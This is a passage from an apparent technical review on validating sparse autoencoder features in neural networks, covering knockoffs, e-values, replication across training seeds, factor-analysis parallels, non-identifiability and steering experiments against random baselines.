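Similar latents create another difficulty, because a knockoff must relate to the other latents in the same way as its original. If the other latents almost determine the original, they almost determine the knockoff as well, so the two are nearly identical and the model can't be used to determine which of them matters. *Rejoinder* reports a simulation in which Gaussian knockoffs had no power for this reason. Large dictionaries contain many overlapping latents, so restricting the test to 512 of them, as Enkhbayar did, also helps to make knockoffs workable, but it leaves more than 98 per cent of the dictionary untested.

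In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera compared Gaussian knockoffs with a method based on switching latents off. Both were tested on GPT-2 Small, using a task in which the model must work out whether Mary or John receives the book. Knockoffs selected none of the 89 candidate latents. Khera's method selected six at a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, and five of them already had published interpretations that fit the task.

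Khera's method uses e-values, which measure evidence on a scale where a latent with no effect averages at most 1. The chance that such a latent reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A researcher can keep adding test sentences and stop at any time without losing this guarantee. If six of 89 latents are to be selected with an expected share of false selections of at most 5 per cent, each of the six needs an e-value of at least 89/(6 × 0.05), or about 297. This rule holds however the latents depend on one another.

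The comparison may be less fair to knockoffs than it looks. At a target of 5 per cent, the knockoff+ rule selects either no latents or at least 20, so it could not have returned a list of six if Khera used it at that target. Knockoffs also test whether a latent helps to predict a label, while Khera's method tests whether the model needs the latent to complete the task.

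## Does a feature that reappears across training runs count as real?

Researchers can test for replication without artificial controls by repeating the analysis and keeping only what reappears. Armstrong and Soelberg recommended splitting a sample in two and analyzing each half, because factors of random numbers should differ between the halves. With SAEs, researchers usually train two from different seeds and look for latents that appear in both.

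### Factors in two halves of a sample

In 1983, Everett used replication to decide how many factors to keep. The analyst splits the respondents into two halves and factors each half separately, which gives two sets of weights for computing a person's score on a factor. The analyst then applies both sets to the same people and correlates the results. If *a* and *b* are the two sets of weights and *R* is the correlation matrix of the tests, the correlation between the scores is

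$$\frac{a^\top R\,b}{\sqrt{(a^\top R\,a)(b^\top R\,b)}}.$$

This is the factor's comparability. The analyst keeps the largest number of factors for which every factor reaches a set level, usually 0.9.

Scores can agree even when the weights have nothing in common. Suppose one half puts all the weight on one reading test and the other half puts it all on another. If the two tests correlate at 0.9, the comparability is 0.9.

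Random halves of a sample contain the same mix of people, so comparing them can't show that a factor depends on that mix. Everett therefore recommended also comparing the sub-populations of a mixed sample with each other.

Real questionnaires can do badly on this test. In *Factor comparability and the advantages of multiple group factor analysis*, Everett and Entrekin studied academics' attitudes to their work and found that only the first unrotated factor had consistently high comparability. They got more comparable factors by deciding in advance which items belonged together. Some of that gain is automatic, because fixing the items that count towards a factor gives both halves similar weights even if the items have little to do with one another.

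### Tucker's congruence coefficient

Analysts can also compare the loadings directly. For two factors with loadings *x*ⱼ and *y*ⱼ on the same variables, Tucker's congruence coefficient is

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2 \,\sum_j y_j^2}}.$$

Tucker's congruence coefficient, which factor analysts use to compare factors, has the same formula as the cosine similarity between two decoder directions. Many analysts have accepted a value of 0.9 as a match. In 2006, Urbano Lorenzo-Seva and Jos ten Berge proposed treating factors as equal above 0.95 and as fairly similar between 0.85 and 0.94.

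Bruce Korth and Ledyard Tucker used simulated data in 1975 to study how high the coefficient goes by chance. A simple calculation shows that random loadings centred on zero typically match at only about 0.2 on 20 variables, as in the target-rotation example. But if each half of the sample gives nine such random factors and the analyst looks for each one's closest counterpart in the other half, that match will typically reach about 0.4.

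Loadings that all have the same sign are a bigger problem. If two factors have loadings that are unrelated but spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, their congruence averages 0.94, because the coefficient does not subtract the mean loading. Ability tests nearly always load positively on a general factor, so the halves can pass a fixed cut-off of 0.9 when they agree on little more than the sign.

### Matching latents from two seeds

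Changing the seed tests whether SAE training learns the same features from different starting weights. It doesn't test for sampling error, as splitting the sample would. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained both SAEs on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so a feature that reflects a quirk of those tokens could appear in both.

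Latents have no fixed order, so they must be paired across two training runs before they can be compared. The Hungarian algorithm gives each latent exactly one partner and maximizes the total cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose applied it once to the encoder weights and once to the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

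Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents. Two sets of random directions would have shared practically none, because a direction's closest match in the other set would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight others. Some latents must therefore reappear in nearly every run and others in almost none.

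The fraction of latents shared across runs fell when Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries or allowed more latents to be active, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with a sparsity penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent of latents in common, but they used smaller dictionaries and the older sparsity penalty.

A latent without a counterpart can still be easy to interpret. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to it and responded to fragments inside longer words.

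### Ninety-six SAEs on one layer

Comparing two SAEs can't show how often a latent reappears across many runs. To estimate this, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They took one SAE as the reference and, for each of its latents, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's. The average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs. This is well above the 42 per cent for Pythia, but this matching rule ignores the encoder and the dictionaries were half the size.

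They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The table gives their results for several designs, all with 16,384 latents.

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
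| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

More training helped only up to a point. After ten billion tokens, about 8 per cent of the TopK latents were still unstable.

Stable and unstable latents also behaved differently. Unstable latents fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for how seldom they fire. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 39 per cent of unstable latents and 11 per cent of stable ones. Many unstable latents seem to respond to how a word is spelled, for example whether it begins with "Tro".

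### The same direction or the same effect

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two latents, but a latent also has to fire on the right tokens. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can add exactly the same direction on entirely different texts, or always fire together and add perpendicular directions, even in SAEs that reconstruct every activation perfectly.

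In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li therefore compared what matched latents do. The experiments used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. Li removed one latent's contribution at a middle or late layer, let the rest of the network run, and recorded the change δ in the output. Li then did the same with the latent's match from another seed, which gave a change δ′. The error of the match, summed over 500 images, is

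$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}.$$

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A matched latent that changes the output in the right direction but only half as much would barely pass.

Each of the three settings had five SAEs. Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE and matched each latent with the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

| Setting | Latents | Active per token | Pairs that pass |
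|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% |

All the passing pairs had both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but 41, 21 and 11 per cent of the pairs above that level failed in the three settings. Studies that count matches at 0.7 therefore overstate how many latents have the same function in both SAEs.

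The geometry explains why 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. Li derives the corresponding error at the layer where the latents act. If *c* is the decoder cosine, ρ the cosine between the latents' activations across tokens, and *r* the ratio of their overall strengths, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Even with the best possible *r*, this error is at least 1 − *c*²ρ², so it can fall below the limit of 0.25 only if *c*ρ is at least 0.87. For example, two latents that fire identically but have a decoder cosine of 0.7 have an error of at least 0.51. A rule based on this error predicted the result of the full test for about 99 per cent of pairs, without running the later layers.

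Li also reassigned the matches at random among the sampled latents. On new images, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed in the three settings, compared with none of 4,608 reassigned pairs. This shows the matching works, but random reassignment is an easy baseline to beat, because two latents chosen at random from thousands rarely have the same effect. Li notes that this control does not isolate the effect of learning the decoder.

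Li also ran two stricter controls. The first matched the trained latents with latents from SAEs whose decoders stayed random, and none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. The second, run in two settings, matched them with latents from SAEs trained on Gaussian surrogates, and one of 5,120 pairs passed. The passing latents therefore depend on something beyond covariances. For SigLIP, the surrogate SAEs also needed 819 active latents per token, compared with 223 for the SAEs trained on real activations, and left slightly more variance unexplained.

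### Artefacts that come back

None of this rules out a mistake shared by every run, because all these runs use the same network and training objective. In the hedging example of Chanin and colleagues, the best single latent blends two correlated features, so every seed that trains successfully should find the same blend. The latent would be reproducible but match neither feature exactly.

SAE designs can also trade accuracy for stability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' table, the ReLU SAE has hardly any unstable latents but explains the least variance. Principal components always replicate on the same data, whether or not they correspond to anything the network uses.

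Sometimes the runs also share their starting weights. Google's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection. Another team had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and the shared seed probably helped them do so.

The same problem may affect *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), which compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents in common with the reference rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million. But in two of the paper's three published examples of matched latents, which come from a ReLU SAE, the latent has the same index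 number in both SAEs. This would be extremely unlikely with independent starting weights, so the SAEs probably started from the same seed, and independent runs might agree less.

A network that has learned nothing provides a better test for artefacts. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The share of latents that recurred across seeds fell sharply, although the latents could still get high auto-interpretability scores. The text, the architecture and the SAE's training are therefore not enough to produce the stability found in the trained GPT-2. The size of the dictionary may have contributed to the drop, because with 16,384 latents for about 50,000 tokens, different runs on a random network may cover different tokens. Repeating the comparison with a wider dictionary would test this explanation.

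Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, instead compared SAEs on a trained Pythia-70M with SAEs on a randomised copy. They paired latents that fired on the same tokens and discarded pairs whose strongest examples shared no meaningful word, which left only 1 per cent of the pairs. They then measured how well the two sets of directions lined up after rotation, and found very low similarity.

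Lan and colleagues conclude that their method detects structure that the network computes, beyond the sparsity of the text. The result is weaker than it looks, because the low similarity between trained and random networks is partly due to poor SAEs. They trained these SAEs on only 100 million tokens, and two SAEs that differed only in their seed had an average similarity of 0.376 at the same layer of the same trained network. Comparisons involving these SAEs generally kept only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs, while comparisons of public SAEs trained on about eight billion tokens kept 20 to 30 per cent.

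Changing the training text removes another thing the runs share, much as Everett's comparison of sub-populations did. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They used five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excludes it. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the SAE directions matched across collections, compared with at most 15 per cent of principal components.

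Principal components are a weak baseline here, because components with nearly equal variance can rotate freely when the data change slightly. SAEs trained on Gaussian surrogates of each text collection would be a fairer baseline. Still, a latent that reappears across collections can't be an accident of one of them.

Peng and colleagues also found that about 70 per cent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had matches in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. They take this as evidence for a fixed set of underlying features. In their theory, an SAE finds the most common features first, so runs should disagree mainly about rare ones. Unstable latents in GPT-2 do fire rarely, as the theory predicts. But common patterns should be the easiest to find again under almost any theory, so the low firing rates are weak evidence that the set is unique.

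### Real features that do not come back

Replication can also reject true features. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions and trained several SAEs on the result. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the SAEs recovered these almost every time. The other 20 all lay in a single plane and reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A random direction in a plane has a cosine of at least 0.7 with a given direction about a quarter of the time, so even some of those matches may have been due to chance.

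All 20 features were real, but many different sets of latents can describe the same plane almost equally well. Ghosh and colleagues make the same point in their theory, where they have to assume that the best dictionary is unique to prove that SAEs converge on matching latents as training data grows.

Something similar may happen in language models. In GPT-2, the directions of unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of stable ones, and the main dimensions from one seed also described the unstable latents of other seeds well. However, these regions have an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space. A random subspace of that size would capture 60 per cent of an average direction's squared length, so only overlap above that level is informative. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their planted example shows a possible cause but doesn't prove that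 it explains every unstable latent.

One-to-one matching also penalises features that one SAE represents with a single latent and another splits among several. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore let a latent divide its weight (its average squared activation) among several counterparts. In two SAEs trained on a very small model of children's stories, one latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" gave 99 per cent of its weight to a latent in the other SAE, but supplied only 55 per cent of that latent's weight. The second latent evidently covered something else as well, which a yes-or-no match would not have shown.

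They also measured where two dictionaries disagree. In three small language models, the weakest latents, which held about 10 per cent of the total weight, accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the mismatch. The strongest, which held half the weight, accounted for only 16 to 29 per cent. Two SAEs can therefore have a low share of matched latents and still agree well on most of what they reconstruct.

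*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. Researchers can also use stability to choose latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had a higher average auto-interpretability score (0.85 versus 0.82). But the training made some of the chosen latents less reproducible, which suggests that directions found in only a few runs can still help to reconstruct the activations.

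## Does beating a random baseline show that the network uses a feature?

A latent that beats shuffled data, random networks and random dictionaries, and reappears with every seed, is very unlikely to be an accident. But rejecting a null model rules out only that null model. The network may still preserve the pattern from the text without using it, or use it for something other than what the latent's label suggests.

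### Structure that the network ignores

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe how the activations are distributed, from features of the model, which the model's computations depend on. An SAE trains on one layer's activations with no information about how later layers use them, so the post argues that it will tend to find features of the activations.

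Suppose a network computes something from two numbers, *x* and *y*. In all its data the points (*x*, *y*) lie on a complicated curve, but the network's computation doesn't use this relationship. Its activations still follow a curve, and an SAE would find latents for short stretches of it. These latents would easily beat Gaussian surrogates, which don't preserve the curve. They would probably also appear in a random network, since random layers preserve much of the structure in their input. A random-network baseline therefore gives some protection against mistaking them for features the network uses.

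That baseline helps less when training creates structure that the network doesn't use. In another example from *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, ten neurons together approximate *x*², and the next layer reads only one direction in their ten-dimensional space. The activations also vary along other directions, and the activations alone don't show which one the next layer reads.

In a case that is easier to check, one neuron outputs *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, and a second outputs −*x* when *x* is negative and 0 otherwise. The next layer adds them to get |*x*|, the size of the number without its sign. An SAE would find one latent for positive numbers and one for negative numbers, with perfect reconstruction and clear labels. Removing either latent would make the network's output wrong for every number of that sign. Yet the network doesn't use the sign. If a researcher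 turns off the positive latent and turns on the negative one at the same strength, the output stays the same.

Commenters on the post replied that researchers can already check a feature by intervening on it and seeing whether the output changes as expected. Apollo's researchers agreed that this gives some evidence, but asked how anyone would know what the output should be after an edit, or distinguish the model's own feature from a nearby direction. Using more layers, as a transcoder does, doesn't guarantee finding the model's own features either. If a layer only rotates the curve, a transcoder trained on that layer's input and output will also find stretches of the curve.

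The post uses constructed examples and does not measure how often real SAEs fail in these ways. Its authors accepted in the comments that the argument is not conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be".

### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Suppose each activation represents a red square, a red circle, a blue square or a blue circle, and is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. The four directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Two different dictionaries, each with four latents, reconstruct these activations perfectly.

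| | By object | By property |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | Red, blue, square, circle |
| Active at once | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of the latents' values | 1.41 | 2 |
| Explained variance | 1 | 1 |

No latent appears in both dictionaries. The closest pairs, such as "red square" and "red", have a cosine similarity of 0.71. An SAE would learn the object dictionary, because it is sparser by both measures in the table.

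Suppose two networks are identical up to this layer, but the next layer reads colour and shape separately in one network and has one neuron for each object in the other. Both networks produce the same activations at this layer for every input, so they get the same score on any measure that uses only those activations, and the same result when that score is compared with surrogates. The choice between the dictionaries is non-identifiable, meaning that both fit the available evidence equally well and more evidence of the same kind won't separate them.

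The sparser dictionary isn't necessarily the one the network uses. Apollo's researchers also pointed out that which dictionary the SAE learns can change with the data. If three colours and three shapes were present at once, in every combination, a dictionary of objects would need nine active latents, while a dictionary of properties would need only six.

One commenter argued that the choice doesn't matter, because the network doesn't use human concepts anyway and a researcher can recover the effect of "red" by adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle". Apollo's researchers answered that the same argument would justify using individual neurons, which describe the activations without any error. The commenter has a point if the aim is to learn what information a layer holds, but the choice matters for predicting what the network will do with a new object, such as a red triangle.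 A network that detects colour separately should still respond to the red, while one with a neuron for each known object may not.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists non-identifiability as one of four failure modes. The examples in this table apply them to SAEs.

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A latent appears with one seed but not the next | More data and seeds, corrections for multiple tests |
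| Misspecification | Single directions describe the circle of weekdays poorly | Reporting how badly the best available explanation fits |
| Non-identifiability | Objects and properties fit equally well | Allowing fewer kinds of explanation, or collecting a new kind of evidence |
| Measure does not match the claim | A probe can detect a concept, and the researcher reports that the network uses it | Measuring what the claim is about; null models catch many cases |

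The paper calls a comparison with randomised networks "a low bar". Such a comparison can't choose between two dictionaries that both beat it.

Interventions have a similar problem when a network does the same thing in two ways. In the paper's example, an input *X* is 0 or 1, two units *A* and *B* both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the signal, so someone who tests one unit at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. A search for the smallest circuit that reproduces the output would find two, *A* alone and *B* alone, with no reason to prefer one.

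The researcher can find out by setting units to chosen values. If *X* is 0 and setting *A* to 1 changes the output to 1, then *A* affects the output. The same test works for *B*. A latent with a near-duplicate could fail a removal test for the same reason as *A*. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the pathways, and the paper treats finding them as an open problem.

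### Causes or summaries?

Psychologists had the same difficulty with factors, and no rule for choosing how many factors to keep resolved it. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) distinguishes two kinds of model. In a reflective model, the unobserved variable causes the scores. For example, being dominant causes people to agree that they would make good military leaders. In a formative model, the variable summarises the scores. Socioeconomic status is formative because a pay rise increases a person's status, not the other way round. Principal components are also formative. Borsboom (2006) writes that test scores "cause" a component only in the sense that they cause their own sum, so the component can't cause the scores.

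A model that fits well may still be the wrong kind of model. Borsboom and colleagues cite a result that a model with five continuous factors implies the same means, variances and covariances as one with six distinct types of people. Parallel analysis can't distinguish the two because it uses only the correlation matrix. They also mention a demonstration that coin tosses, treated as answers to test questions, fit a standard model of ability perfectly. Parallel analysis would usually prevent that mistake, because the tosses are uncorrelated.

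Even if the factor model is correct, the scores don't fully determine the factor. This is the problem of factor indeterminacy. Suppose that the test scores predict a share ρ² of the factor's variance, and the rest is uncorrelated with every score. Reversing the sign of the unpredictable part gives another factor that fits the scores exactly as well. The correlation between the two factors is

$$\rho^2 - (1-\rho^2) = 2\rho^2 - 1.$$

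With three tests that each load at 0.5 on one factor, ρ² is 0.5 and the correlation between two candidates for the factor can be as low as 0, so two uncorrelated variables could equally well be the factor. With ten tests that load at 0.7, the correlation is at least 0.81. An SAE's encoder computes the values of its latents exactly, so their ambiguity comes from the choice of dictionary instead.

Borsboom and colleagues argue that anyone who uses a reflective model has to be a realist and assume that the variable exists independently of the test. Unless intelligence exists in this way, a psychologist can't be wrong about how much of it someone has. The rival view, operationalism, treats the variable as nothing more than the procedure that measures it. Borsboom and colleagues object that every set of questions would then define its own variable. Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism*, explains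 the dominance of realism in psychological measurement as a reaction to operationalism. But the argument for realism only shows what users of the model have to assume, and that assumption may be false.

Borsboom and colleagues also argue that differences in a factor may cause differences between people's scores, but that the standard model does not describe what happens within any one person. Weinberger objected in 2015 that a cause has to operate within individuals. In *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models.

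Suppose 70 per cent of people at a certain level of intelligence answer a question correctly. Each of them might have a 70 per cent chance of getting it right, or 70 per cent might always get it right and the rest never. Data from a single testing session can't distinguish these possibilities. To find out, a psychologist would have to ask the same person many times and erase the person's memory after each answer.

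Researchers can test whether a direction in a language model affects its output. The model's weights normally stay the same between runs, so a researcher can run the same text repeatedly, change the activation along one direction at one token, which changes what later layers receive, and compare the outputs. Researchers can also retrain a small network on data without the pattern in question, such as points that no longer lie on a curve.

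### Steering a latent that stands out

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used interventions to check the labels of latents. They asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, 20 introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, and 20 practical ones on topics such as recipes and car repairs. They collected 100 answers to each and averaged the values of about 32,000 latents over every answer.

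They then compared the practical answers with introspective answers that used words such as "consciousness". The largest difference for any latent was 31.55. When they reassigned the answers to the groups at random 200 times, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, which gives a p-value of about 0.005.

This null model is easy to reject, because we would expect some latents to respond differently to philosophy and recipes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a different ranking to choose latents for close study, and the latent with the largest difference came 15th in it. The top latent in that ranking had a difference of 11.87, still far above the random results, 95 per cent of which were between 0.60 and 3.34.

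To steer a latent, they added a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation at every token. One high-ranking latent was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it fired most strongly on answers where the model denied having personal thoughts or emotions. They steered this latent while asking the model eight questions, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each. For scale, activations at this layer had an average length of about 1,577.

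| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At a strength of 500, the disclaimer rate fell and the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. If the direction simply produced disclaimers, strengthening it should have kept the rate high. But some of the fall may have occurred because steering damaged the model's writing. Only 12 of these 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering.

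A similarly labelled latent in Gemma-2-2B-it gave a cleaner result. Suppressing it at a strength of −200 lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97 to 61 per cent. The share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6 to 100 per cent, and the text stayed as varied as before. The label predicts the fall in disclaimers but not the new voice, so it seems incomplete rather than wrong. This result comes from 36 answers to three questions.

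The study doesn't show how often labels fail in this way. A screen of 50 Qwen latents found no further convincing case, but Qwen's text was already breaking down at the strengths needed to change its style. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also based their labels on the answers they had collected. Labels drawn from a wider range of text might have covered the second voice too.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

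Guo and colleagues prove a more general result. Correlations, probe weights and similar scores that researchers use to discover latents depend only on naturally occurring activations and outputs, which generally don't determine what an intervention will do.

Suppose two entries of an activation are always equal on natural text, and the output depends only on the second. The first entry predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but changing it alone has no effect. Because the two entries never differ on natural text, more text can't show which one the network uses. The proof extends this to any direction along which natural activations don't vary.

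The missing information is in the gradient, ∇*F*, which gives the rate at which the output *F* changes as each entry of the activation changes. If an intervention adds Δ(*H*) to the activation *H*, its average effect is approximately

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right].$$

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues tested the gradient's predictions on four language models by switching off single latents and checking whether the correct answer became more or less likely. Among latents that had an effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, while a linear probe did so in 17 to 35 per cent.

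The probe did worse than coin flips partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probe used only the last token of each prompt. In three of the models, it predicted almost no effect for about a third of the selected latents even though the gradient predicted a noticeable one, nearly always because those latents never fired on that token.

The gradient is reliable only for moderate changes. It usually gave the right direction when the steering strength matched a latent's highest natural value, but it was badly wrong for most latents at five times that strength. Researchers who steer strongly therefore have to run the intervention itself.

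### A random baseline for interventions

Adding any sufficiently long vector to an activation can disturb the output, so an intervention needs its own null model, usually a random direction of equal size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three latents in Qwen at once, including the disclaimer latent. Some of the resulting recipes kept their usual layout but had invented codes in place of content. As a control, they compared these answers with answers under 50 random directions, each scaled to distort the activations by about the same amount.

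| | Three latents | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the activation, relative to normal | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| Cosine with the original activation | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Answers with invented codes | 7 of 72 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Answers that a standard check flags as broken | 4.2% | 8.5% |

Suppressing the three latents produced invented codes far more often than suppressing random directions did. But the random directions did more damage by the standard check, which looks for loops and very short answers. The result therefore depends on the measure. If the researchers chose to count invented codes after seeing what suppressing the latents did, that measure favours the latents. Choosing the measure on one set of answers and applying it to another would be safer.

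A latent can have a much larger effect than random directions without closely matching the direction the network reads. In Gemma-2-2B, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given direction. If the next layer reads a single direction, a latent with a cosine of 0.2 to it would have about ten times the effect of a typical random direction.

Other latents from the same dictionary make a stricter baseline. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed five other sets of three latents, all active on practical answers and matched in combined length. None of the 360 answers contained the codes, but the standard check flagged 8 to 54 per cent of them as broken, depending on the set. The codes therefore seem specific to suppressing the original three latents, but suppressing other latents can also break answers. Researchers could also draw random directions with the covariances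 of real activations, as Korznikov and colleagues did for their frozen decoders. The causal-editing scores of those decoders varied with how much of the decoder was trainable.

As with any search over latents, a researcher who steers with 50 latents and reports the largest effect should compare it with the largest effect from each of many sets of 50 random directions.

Comparing a latent with random directions of equal size tests whether the output is unusually sensitive to the latent, but not whether the latent's label is correct. To test the label, the researcher also needs to check outputs that should stay the same if it is correct. For example, replacing "red" with "blue" should change the network's answers about colour but not its answers about shape, and this should hold for both circles and squares.
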